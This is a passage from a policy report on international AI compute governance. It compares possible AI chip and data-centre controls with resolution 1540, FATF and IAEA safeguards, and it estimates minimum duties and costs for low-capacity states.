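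In the Caribbean, the UN's regional disarmament centre has been introducing guides on control lists and licensing, including lists tailored to the region. A tailored list could spare officers from learning about goods their ports rarely handle, and it could fit into existing searches for drugs and guns. UNODA and SAIIA mention the guides as a possible lesson for Africa but give no evidence that Caribbean officers now stop more illicit cargo.

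Southern Africa offers a clearer case of a government choosing the subject itself. According to U4, Namibia's representative raised poaching and the illegal wildlife trade at ESAAMLG, the regional anti-money-laundering body, in 2013 or 2014. ESAAMLG's secretariat then began to study the scale of these crimes, who committed them, how buyers paid and how criminals laundered the proceeds. Malawi, another member, had some successful wildlife cases by 2018, but U4 does not trace any case to the study, so the study's effect on enforcement is unknown.

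### Ownership or late consultation?

Local ownership should mean that a government at least helps choose the problem and can postpone measures that don't fit, not just that its officials are invited to a workshop. Its willingness to spend some of its own money is a good sign that it wants the result.

In the wildlife project, Namibia chose the problem to work on. In the 2004 debate on resolution 1540, smaller states mainly commented on a draft that the permanent members had already spent months negotiating. They won some changes, but the agenda was largely fixed before they were consulted. The AU's 2011 model anti-terrorism law falls between these cases, because the AU developed it itself but did so partly to carry out duties that the UN Security Council had imposed.

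The free trade proposal also mixes African and outside influence. A South African institute helped write it, the trade area's secretariat cooperated, and African customs, aviation and nuclear specialists were among its reviewers. But the European Union and the United States paid for it, and it starts from resolution 1540 rather than from African governments' own views about which dangerous goods worry them most. Some of those governments might start with the commercial chemicals that al-Shabaab uses in bombs. That would address a local danger, but these bombs are conventional weapons and so fall outside the resolution's main purpose.

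More local control also has risks, because a government's priorities may differ from those of its citizens. Rosand and colleagues describe governments using counter-terrorism laws against journalists and political opponents. Lucey criticises African governments for relying too much on force, and the AU for failing to hold its members accountable for abuses that feed extremism. Both want civil society to have a larger role, which would make it harder for a government to present its own interests as local needs.

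Rosand and colleagues also recommend that the Council work with regional bodies to review its counter-terrorism requirements region by region, and give lower priority to those that are outdated or redundant. This would go further than consultation because it could reduce a region's workload. The Council made no such change when it renewed CTED's mandate in December 2025.

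## Where would AI controls depend on states with no AI industry?

Most countries have hardly any AI chips, so a customs service that sees little reason to look for centrifuge parts would probably see even less reason to look for AI chips. AI controls could still depend on these countries if chips, customers or copies of models passed through them.

### Where the chips and models are

Training and running a modern AI model takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Few companies can supply the chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. China is building up its own chip industry. The most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance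 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates how much electrical power AI data centres could draw in 2024:

| Place | AI data-centre capacity | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| World | 13.8 GW | 100% |
| North America | 9.3 GW | 67% |
| United States | 9.2 GW | 67% |
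| Three largest national markets | About 11.2 GW | 81% |
| Ten largest national markets | About 12.8 GW | 93% |
| All other countries | About 1 GW | 7% |

More than 180 countries share that last gigawatt, while the US state of Tennessee alone has 1.1 GW. Companies have built many more data centers since 2024, but the pattern looks similar. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts over 90% of leading firms' projected AI compute in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

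Africa has over 140 commercial data centres of all types, not only those built for AI, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). Nearly all are in five countries: South Africa (64), Nigeria (28), Kenya (19), Morocco (14) and Egypt (13). Much of West and Central Africa has blackouts every day, and African companies and researchers have had to rent computing power in Europe or the United States. Many African governments would have almost nothing to inspect at home.

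### Which AI rules are binding

The best-known binding law is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). These developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A 2023 US executive order also required developers and large cloud providers to report, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

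Elsewhere, most rules are advisory. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer but some influence over how people use AI. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Most of the responsible agencies received their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, so they regulate the banks, platforms and other businesses they already supervised.

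No international rule on AI yet resembles resolution 1540. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither requires states to control anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in April that international proposals to control compute were still ideas or in early negotiation. One proposal would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which binds only the states that join.

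The Council of Europe, a European human rights body, negotiated an AI treaty that non-member states can also join. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, but none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. If governments later extended such rules to every state, many states would again be joining a system others had designed.

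### Five ways such a state could matter

A state without an AI industry could affect controls through its ports, its laws or its companies:

| Channel | State function involved | Evidence of a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chips pass through on their way elsewhere | Customs and export licensing | Strong: seizures and prosecutions |
| A foreign firm runs a data centre there | Licensing and inspection of data centres | Good, although lawyers dispute which past uses were illegal |
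| A local company buys chips or rents compute for a hidden customer | Company registry, police and financial intelligence unit | Good for front companies in general, weak for those in poor states |
| Someone copies model weights there | Computer-crime police and controls on intangible exports | Mainly an inference from how easily files can be copied |
| A developer moves there to avoid rules | Company law and AI regulation | Mainly an inference from differences between national rules |

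### Chips sent through third countries

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A smuggler can evade the restriction by naming a buyer in a country that needs no licence. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors described shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises this case and four other American prosecutions, with 14 defendants in all.

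Another of the five concerns equipment sold to a buyer in Southeast Asia and made by Super Micro Computer, an American server company that is not a defendant. In August 2025, the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers there. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummy units and that the real machines had already gone to China. In December, the night before a US government inspection, some of those involved allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines. One broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, and another defendant has pleaded not guilty.

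In a similar case, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers ended up in China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its officials were almost certainly familiar with the goods.

Malaysian customs has caught some shipments itself. On 15 October 2026, officers at the country's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, in a free trade zone. The servers had been declared as electric components. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), customs linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. The goods were being shipped from one Asian country to another.

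Malaysia and Singapore later stepped up their investigations, and a Chinese national faces charges over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Indictments are allegations, and the seizures can't show how many shipments got through. But authorities in at least four places describe very similar methods.

Customs officers can check these servers more easily than they could have checked Khan's aluminium parts. Each of the 30 seized machines was worth about $400,000, and a technician can quickly tell an AI server from an ordinary electrical component, but an officer still needs a reason to open the box. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that did not exist.

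### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) began requiring a permit for all exports, trans-shipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of American origin. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) described this as a way to close gaps while the government considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods. The requirement relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all clause for unlisted goods. Under that clause, a trader who knows or has reason to suspect that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

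The law may be narrower than the announcement. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim pointed out that section 12 concerns weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, a trader who expects the chips to train a commercial chatbot in China has no duty to notify anyone. But the directive is broader in one respect, because it covers advanced chips from any country. Knowingly breaking the rule carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.4 million), or both, according to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025).

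Customs seems to have adopted the broad reading in practice. Officials said the servers seized in October 2026 lacked the required permit, and the reported case involves export controls and false declarations, with no mention of a weapons programme. A court could still take the narrower view. Listing the chips would settle the question, but a year after the announcement Malaysia still called them "unlisted" goods in its July 2026 trade notification, WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

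The same notification cites resolution 1540 as a basis for the licence. Malaysia has used a universal duty on weapons of mass destruction to justify a control on AI chips, without any new decision by the Security Council. Other states with a catch-all clause could do the same, but many African states have no control list and would have less to build on.

Malaysia also relies on the exporting country's judgement. Permit applicants must include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Malaysian officials therefore don't have to decide whether an unfamiliar Chinese buyer is acceptable to the US government. A smaller state could copy this requirement at little cost, although its officers would still have to notice shipments that arrive without a permit application.

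### Data centres and rented compute

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China by renting computing time in another country and sending its data over the internet. Chinese firms have trained models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

The US Commerce Department responded in November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American-owned company that meets reporting conditions. Exporters also need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. That group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according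 to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model announced in 2022. The limit applies to a single site or several linked sites that work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also applies if an operator changes its customers after buying the chips. Operators that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. The law firm, which advises companies on these rules, thinks some of the department's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are open to dispute.

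The rule places most of the work on companies. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The host government has no formal task, but in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This resembles FATF's grey list more than a Security Council resolution, since one government sets the standard and the penalty is economic. The department would have to distinguish states that tolerate evasion from states that can't detect it, and the two may look much alike.

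Foreign ownership gives outside governments another way to apply controls. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, with data up to 2024. American companies accounted for 56% of the investment in AI projects and domestic operators for 19%. The study could not attribute most of the remainder to any country. The United States can regulate an American operator in Kenya or Brazil directly, whether or not the local authorities can inspect it. It has less direct power over a local or Chinese operator, so the host state's cooperation would matter more in those cases.

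A large data centre is also hard to hide. Ansari notes that electricity meters record how much power a site uses and that infrared images can reveal undeclared sites by their heat. These methods can't show who is using the chips, or distinguish training an AI model from running a climate simulation. Finding that out requires the operator's customer records.

Customers can obscure those records by acting through another company. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that a property firm in the United States that had never completed a property deal bought chips bound for China. A customer can also split its work between several cloud providers, so none of them sees the whole order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps a presumption that the United States will refuse licences for Chinese-headquartered firms in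 third countries, but officials can apply it only if they know who the real parent company is.

This is the most plausible route by which a very poor or very small state could matter. It requires only a registry that accepts companies without checking who owns them, a weakness FATF found in most jurisdictions, and doesn't depend on a port or reliable power supply. The five American prosecutions don't show that chip buyers have used the weakest registries, and a buyer from a country with no data centres might attract suspicion, though less when renting compute online than when ordering 500 servers.

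Some states could act without a chip law. Singapore brought fraud and money-laundering charges against four people, and fresh charges against four companies, over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, according to Hsiao's *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (2026). Most poorer countries also outlaw fraud and money laundering, partly because of FATF, but Singapore has the advantage of investigators who can trace the money.

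### Copies of models

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. A thief could send a copy to a server in any country with a good connection, and the owner would still have the original.

In principle, the host state could treat this as computer crime or as an unlicensed export of technology. Few low-capacity states could act in time, because police would have to find the right file on the right server before someone copied it again. The developer is much better placed to prevent the theft.

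The United States briefly planned a worldwide control on some model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a January 2025 rule that covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced it, and a November 2026 rule removed the export category for weights. American controls on third countries now focus on chips and access to them.

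China, by contrast, published a draft in October 2026 that would add 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The proposed prohibitions include the core technology of models trained on important state data.

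For a third country, the main distinction is between using a model online and hosting it. A company in Nairobi could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website or app, but the developer would need approval to install the same model on a Kenyan server. The draft exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. China would do the licensing, and Kenya would have no new duty.

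### Developers who move

A developer could also register in a country with no AI rules. Schwab and colleagues' findings suggest it would have many to choose from, although Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

A company would often gain little by moving to avoid regulation. The EU's rules apply to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. Schwab and colleagues also describe an argument that companies can comply in strict markets without leaving them, because they can keep one model worldwide and vary only the paperwork. A developer that did move would still need chips, engineers and electricity. It would probably put its headquarters in the new country and rent compute elsewhere, so lax company registration is a bigger concern than secret laboratories.

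### Trading hubs or low-capacity states?

The third countries in the chip cases are mostly trading hubs, and none of the five countries newly subject to American licences is a least developed country. Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan have large electronics industries and ports. The Khan network chose Dubai and Malaysia for similar reasons.

A smuggler needs a destination where a large order looks normal. A hundred AI servers bound for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur would not surprise a supplier, but the same order from Chad would. The evidence is also skewed towards places where large orders are normal, because investigators look where most chips go and could miss a small diversion through an unlikely country.

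Stricter rules could push chip smugglers out of the five countries on the American list, just as Dubai's stricter rules pushed traffickers to Malaysia. The smugglers would most likely move to places with good air freight and a growing data-centre business. The American rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries, so the department evidently expects some smugglers to move. This is a stronger reason to watch the next few hubs closely than to demand the same chip controls from all 193 UN members.

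### How chips and weights differ from weapons materials

Resolution 1540 deals with materials and equipment, and people who want a similar system for AI usually begin with chips. Chips and weights present very different problems:

| Question | Nuclear material and centrifuge parts | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply it? | Few sources of bomb material, but machine shops in many countries can make parts | A few designers and manufacturers | Any holder of a copy |
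| Can inspectors count it? | Material can be weighed; ordinary-looking parts are hard to track | Yes, if they check the machine and not just its sticker | No, since a copy leaves the original in place |
| Can someone use it from abroad? | No | Yes, by renting access | Yes |
| Can a government get it back? | Yes, if it finds it | Yes, and old chips lose value | Perhaps, for one private copy; not after publication |

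Ansari gives three reasons for regulating compute: large training runs are detectable because they use so much power, governments can deny access to chips, and regulators can count the operations. Because few companies make the chips, governments can also do at the source much of the checking that Resolution 1540 leaves to every border post. A government could record each chip when it leaves the factory, before it reaches a country with few customs officers.

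The comparison with uranium is less convincing after the chip is sold, because most uses of advanced chips are legal and finding one in a data centre proves little. Ansari notes that export controls depend on somebody being able to verify how a buyer uses the chips, but provide no way to do so. If other countries learn to make competitive chips, controls at today's factories will cover less of the supply. Ansari thinks the opportunity to control supply this way is already narrowing.

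Resolution 1540's approach is a poor fit for AI model weights. When officials seized Khan's centrifuge parts, Libya could not use them, but seizing one copy of a model leaves the others usable. Once a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may download them, and no customs service or court can recall every copy. Controls can be applied reliably only before publication, which gives the developer's home state far more influence than the states where people later use the model.

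### Falling costs and fixed thresholds

Today's concentration of compute may not last, and a threshold fixed in law can become outdated even sooner. If an H100 chip runs at 40% of its top speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A data centre with 760 such chips, roughly the new American limit, could finish it in just over a year.

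If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost less than $2 million after six years. Companies and universities in many more countries could then exceed the threshold, and their governments would need someone to receive and check reports. But if a better training method needs a tenth of the computation, a developer can build an equally capable model with 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold.

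Legislators could raise the threshold to keep the number of regulated models small. According to Ansari, the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. But a higher threshold would exempt models that were considered risky when the law passed, even though they would be no safer. Keeping the threshold where it is, or lowering it to allow for better methods, would bring in more developers and more states each year. The EU can update its threshold, but the AI Act has no automatic formula for doing so.

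The threshold also depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. Ansari found that the EU, the former American system and Britain all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Chips that could securely count their own operations might help. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, by which time a training run of 10^25 operations could be within reach of many countries that have no AI regulator today.

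## What minimum AI duties could these states carry out?

Suppose that in 2027 the Security Council required all 193 UN members to control AI chips and large data centres. Each state would have to pass a law, name an agency, license chip exports and transit, inspect data centres, and send a first report within a year. No such rule is close to adoption, but the record of earlier universal duties gives a fair idea of how states would carry it out.

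### Predictions for a universal AI duty

The confidence levels below are judgements based on the record of resolution 1540, the North Korea sanctions and FATF.

| Prediction | Confidence | How AI could break the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| About two-thirds of states would report within a year or so of the deadline, and at least ten would still be missing after ten years | 75% | AI models can draft reports, so more might arrive on time |
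| After ten years, African states would have fewer than half of the required trade controls on record | 85% | Governments that want data centres may pass laws to reassure suppliers |
| Checks on transit cargo, brokers and hidden customers would lag furthest behind the law | 90% | Chips that reported their own location would need fewer border checks |
| Most evasion by value would pass through trading hubs and states with growing data-centre industries | 85% | A front company can rent compute from anywhere |
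| Economic pressure would bring new laws within about three years but have a much smaller effect on the number of cases | 70% | A country with few chips has little to lose from a chip ban |
| Training alone would produce no lasting rise in seizures or investigations | 65% | AI tools might help untrained officers recognise listed goods |

In an early count, about 65% of states had reported under resolution 1540, and about 17 had still not reported twelve years after the deadline. The Comoros, an island state with fewer than a million people, sent its first report in late 2018, according to the 1540 Committee's chair. A ministry with no legal drafter can now have an AI model write a report or a bill in an afternoon. Reports might then arrive sooner, but readers could learn even less from them, because a fluent report would not show that anyone had asked customs officials what they do.

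FATF's kind of pressure may not work well for AI controls either. The grey list works because almost every economy needs foreign banks, but a country that imports hardly any AI chips loses little if it can't buy them. Cutting off cloud services or AI models would do more harm, but mainly to schools, hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the evasion.

The biggest difference for AI is that states have less time. After 18 years, the 1540 Committee had recorded only about half of the possible border and export controls, and an AI law that took even half that long to put into practice would probably cover the wrong chips. Duties that a state can carry out within a year or two with its existing staff are therefore more useful than a complete system that arrives late.

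### What current proposals leave out

Proposals to control AI say little about the staff that poorer states would need, while UN discussions of capacity rarely specify any duties.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above a set limit. It would include a global chip registry, identity checks on customers, export controls, and chips that stop working after a fixed amount of computation. They say they do not assume that institutions are ready. That is reasonable for a blueprint, but a registry goes out of date if nobody in the country where chips are sold records the sale.

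Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check the developers, and the public can trust that AI serves good purposes. Developers would do most of this work, which suits countries that have no AI developers. Britain also offers other governments the expertise of its AI Security Institute. But the announcement doesn't mention what a state without an AI industry would have to do, or who would pay for it. No least developed country is an individual G20 member, although the African Union has a seat. FATF's standards spread far beyond its members, so it would be better to settle these questions before the compact spreads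 too.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs' summary, published on UN Innovation Network's page *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists technical and institutional capacity among the persistent divides between countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* notes calls for more investment in computing power, skills and institutions. These aims are useful, but they don't specify operational duties, such as what a customs service should do with a suspicious server.

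In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI framework with independent oversight and acknowledged that countries differ in their ability to deal with AI's dangers (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)). He has also proposed a Global Fund for AI that would help developing countries build regulatory skills as well as infrastructure, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. The fund is only a proposal, but it is the most direct answer to the capacity problem so far.

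Agreement on binding duties looks distant. Two days after Guterres spoke, a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia proposed the text, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and the full Assembly is due to consider it in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft concerns non-military AI and would affirm the UN's role in discussing the subject. Governments this divided over a non-binding text are unlikely to agree soon on inspections.

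### Four ways to divide the work

| Design | What a state with no AI industry does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties for all | Runs a full system of licences, inspections and border checks | Leaves no gaps on paper | Uses scarce staff where there is almost nothing to control |
| Duties triggered by activity | Declares that it is below a threshold, and does more if a large data centre or chip trade arrives | Puts the work where the chips are | Somebody has to notice when activity crosses the threshold |
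| Controls at the source | Almost nothing | Relies on chip makers, cloud firms and exporting states that have the skills | Does little once chips have changed hands; gives a few governments great power |
| Shared regional services | Names a contact and sends technical questions to a regional office | Lets small states share specialists | Needs steady funding, and the office can't search or arrest anyone |

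Giving all states identical duties would probably lead them to adopt controls they can't operate, again repeating the worst feature of the 1540 record. These duties would also take up the time of officials who might otherwise answer a foreign request.

Controls at the source can do the most for the least money. Cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips a customer uses and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors used for AI. About 150 governments would therefore have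 no public cloud region to inspect.

But controls at the source would leave a few governments in charge. A chip maker also can't open a crate in a foreign port, so it needs help from local officials when a shipment goes missing.

Regional offices could supply specialists whom a small customs service would rarely use. An officer could send photographs of a server and its serial number to the office and hold the cargo until a technician replied. The office would need a regular budget so that it didn't have to find a donor for each case. Requests for assistance under Resolution 1540 that were still pending in March 2019 dated back to 2010, according to the UN Security Council (2019).

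The most workable arrangement combines three of the designs. Chip makers, cloud firms and exporting states would do most of the checking, countries would take on larger duties once they host or trade a lot of compute, and regional specialists would help with technical questions. Every state would still need a few basic duties so that foreign investigators had someone to contact.

### How the 1540 Committee adjusts to each state

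When the 1540 Committee considers how a state carries out the resolution, it takes into account the state's circumstances, such as whether the state makes or stores sensitive materials and whether its ports handle transit cargo. The Committee calls this approach "specificity". Every state has the same legal duty, but the Committee can adjust what it expects of each one.

This works fairly well for securing materials, because the experts can mark those rows of the matrix "not applicable", as they did for Solomon Islands. They don't mark trade-control rows this way, so a blank one could mean either a dangerous gap or a sensible decision to postpone a measure the country hardly needs.

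Officials also can't know in advance which measures they may delay. Flexibility meant to help small ministries can create work for them, because they would have to explain their country's circumstances to the Committee's overstretched experts.

An AI body could avoid this by publishing its categories first. For instance, a state with no data centre above a stated size would not need an inspection plan, and a state that re-exported no listed chips would not need a licensing office. The Committee's approach does have an advantage worth keeping, because the resolution exempts no state and so none can refuse to act by claiming that the rules don't apply to it.

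### Why the IAEA tightened its exemption

The IAEA chose a formal exemption. Most states have agreed to let the agency check all their nuclear material, which normally involves detailed accounts and regular inspections. In 1974 the agency introduced the Small Quantities Protocol, which suspended most of the detailed procedures for a state as long as it had little or no nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility.

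The original version suspended too much, because a state could hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them and the IAEA could not inspect the country to check whether it still qualified. The exemption therefore depended on the state's own claim to be below the limits.

In June 2005 the IAEA's governing board agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the system. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had proposed two remedies. According to *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005), he preferred to stop offering the protocol and ask states that had one to give it up, because those states would then have to send regular accounts and accept routine inspections. The Arms Control Association reports that the board chose the other remedy, which was to keep the protocol with stricter terms.

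The new text, in IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), made three changes:

1. A state with an existing or planned nuclear facility could no longer use the protocol.
2. Each state had to send an initial report on its nuclear material, and tell the agency about a new facility as soon as it decided to build or authorise one.
3. The agency regained the right to inspect.

The lighter system remained in place after these changes. A state can submit its routine information in one annual report, and most of the other procedures remain suspended.

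The new terms took much longer to adopt than to write, because each state with an old protocol had to agree to the change. In 2005, 76 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System*. By June 2025, 86 states were using the revised version, but 13 still had the original (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). Saudi Arabia gave up its old protocol only in 2024, after spending years building a research reactor.

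The IAEA now declines to draw any conclusion about whether states with the original protocol are using their nuclear material peacefully. It reports that six states amended or gave up an original protocol in 2024, so this mild pressure may be helping. But the agency was also offering assistance, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two.

Even Somalia, which has never reported under resolution 1540, has negotiated a safeguards agreement with the revised protocol. The board approved it in the year to June 2025. This legal step doesn't show that anyone in Somalia can account for nuclear material, but the light duty evidently didn't deter the government from negotiating.

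A light set of AI duties should therefore begin with a declaration of what the country hosts, require notice when somebody decides to build, and allow outside visits. It should also let an international body update the terms for everyone at once, because separate exchanges of letters could take 20 years, which is too slow for AI. An annual report would be too slow for the largest projects, because a company can install chips in an existing building within months.

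### A minimum set for a state of one million people

Consider a state of one million people with one international airport, one container port, a national power company and no large data centre. It already has customs, company and mutual legal assistance laws. Assume that an official costs $30,000 a year, including overheads. The state could carry out four duties:

| Duty | Change in law | People involved | Full-time posts |
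|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a contact point and send a one-page annual return | Ministerial order | One official and a deputy | 0.25 |
| Notify an international office of large compute projects | Regulation under the electricity or planning law | The same official, with information from the power company | 0.25 |
| Cooperate with customs abroad on listed chips | Regulation to hold suspicious cargo and check serial numbers | Two customs officers | 0.5 |
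| Help foreign investigators | Amendment, if police can't already preserve company and cloud records quickly | One police officer and one prosecutor | 0.5 |

The work comes to 1.5 posts shared by six people, most of whom would keep their existing jobs. Salaries would cost about $45,000 a year. Another $35,000 for training, travel and legal advice brings the total to $80,000.

A low-capacity state could realistically carry out the notification duty through its power company. The new American limit for supplying certain data centres is roughly 760 H100 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site with that many chips needs about 1 megawatt. The power company will usually see a request for a connection that large before the site opens, and its staff don't need to understand AI. Ansari notes that no published study gives the rate of false alarms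 from power monitoring, but here a false alarm would require only a telephone call to ask what the builder plans to install. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power threshold would have to fall over time.

A full licensing system might need 19 people: a director, three licensing officers, two technical specialists, five customs officers, two data-centre inspectors, three investigators, a prosecutor and two support staff. The five customs officers could staff only one post around the clock, since a week has 168 hours and each officer works about 35. Salaries would come to $570,000, and software, equipment and training might add $400,000. The total of $970,000 is about 12 times the cost of the minimum set.

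The country would also need a new act, a control list, and rules on licences, transit, brokering and technology sent by email. If the office received 20 licence applications a year, it would handle about one per employee, so its specialists would get little practice.

These staffing figures are assumptions. An air-freight hub would need more customs time, and a country with poor company records would need more help with investigations. But even at three times the estimated work, the minimum set would need fewer than five posts. Most small states with a functioning government could probably have it working within two years (70% confidence), though a government that controls little beyond its capital might still fail to answer phone calls.

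The four duties would rarely uncover a smuggler by themselves, but they would let officials act when an exporting state, a cloud company or an intelligence agency told them where to look. Authorities found the important shipments in the Khan case this way. An international office could test the arrangement cheaply by sending each contact two mock requests a year, perhaps to locate a server or identify a company's owner. How quickly the contact answered correctly would be better evidence of capacity than another written report.

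### Would lighter duties create havens?

Smugglers could move to countries with lighter duties, as they moved from Dubai to Malaysia. For physical chips, an activity trigger reduces this risk because a country's duties grow when large orders start arriving.

Front companies that rent compute abroad are a harder problem because there is no hardware for customs to find. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal limit. But someone with enough front companies could stay below the warning level at each provider.

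A small state can help by finding out who owns a company and sharing that information. FATF already expects governments to have this information, so a second rule for AI would mostly duplicate a requirement they have yet to fully meet. Light duties would allow some evasion, but so would a full chip licensing law if the company registry still had too few staff to check owners.

### Tiers, fairness and access

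ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, argues that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most existing rules, while those most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say. Different levels of duty could worsen this imbalance if a few governments assigned countries to levels by wealth or alliance. The American rule of January 2025, since abandoned, would have sorted countries into groups with different access to chips.

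The IAEA offers a fairer model. It estimates how quickly a state could produce material for a bomb, given its technical capabilities. It gives more attention to possible routes that would take two years or less than to those that would take five years or more. The agency says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". An AI body could likewise base a country's duties on how much compute it hosts or trades, regardless of its income.

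A lower tier should reduce a country's paperwork but not its vote or its right to buy chips. The steps between tiers also need to be small. A government that had to go from 1.5 posts to 19 when it built its first national data centre might delay the project or fail to declare it.

Poorer states will probably expect something in return for their cooperation. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and AI capacity-building in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent, combining limits on nuclear weapons with cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries consider that bargain poorly kept, so a vague promise of access to AI may not persuade them.

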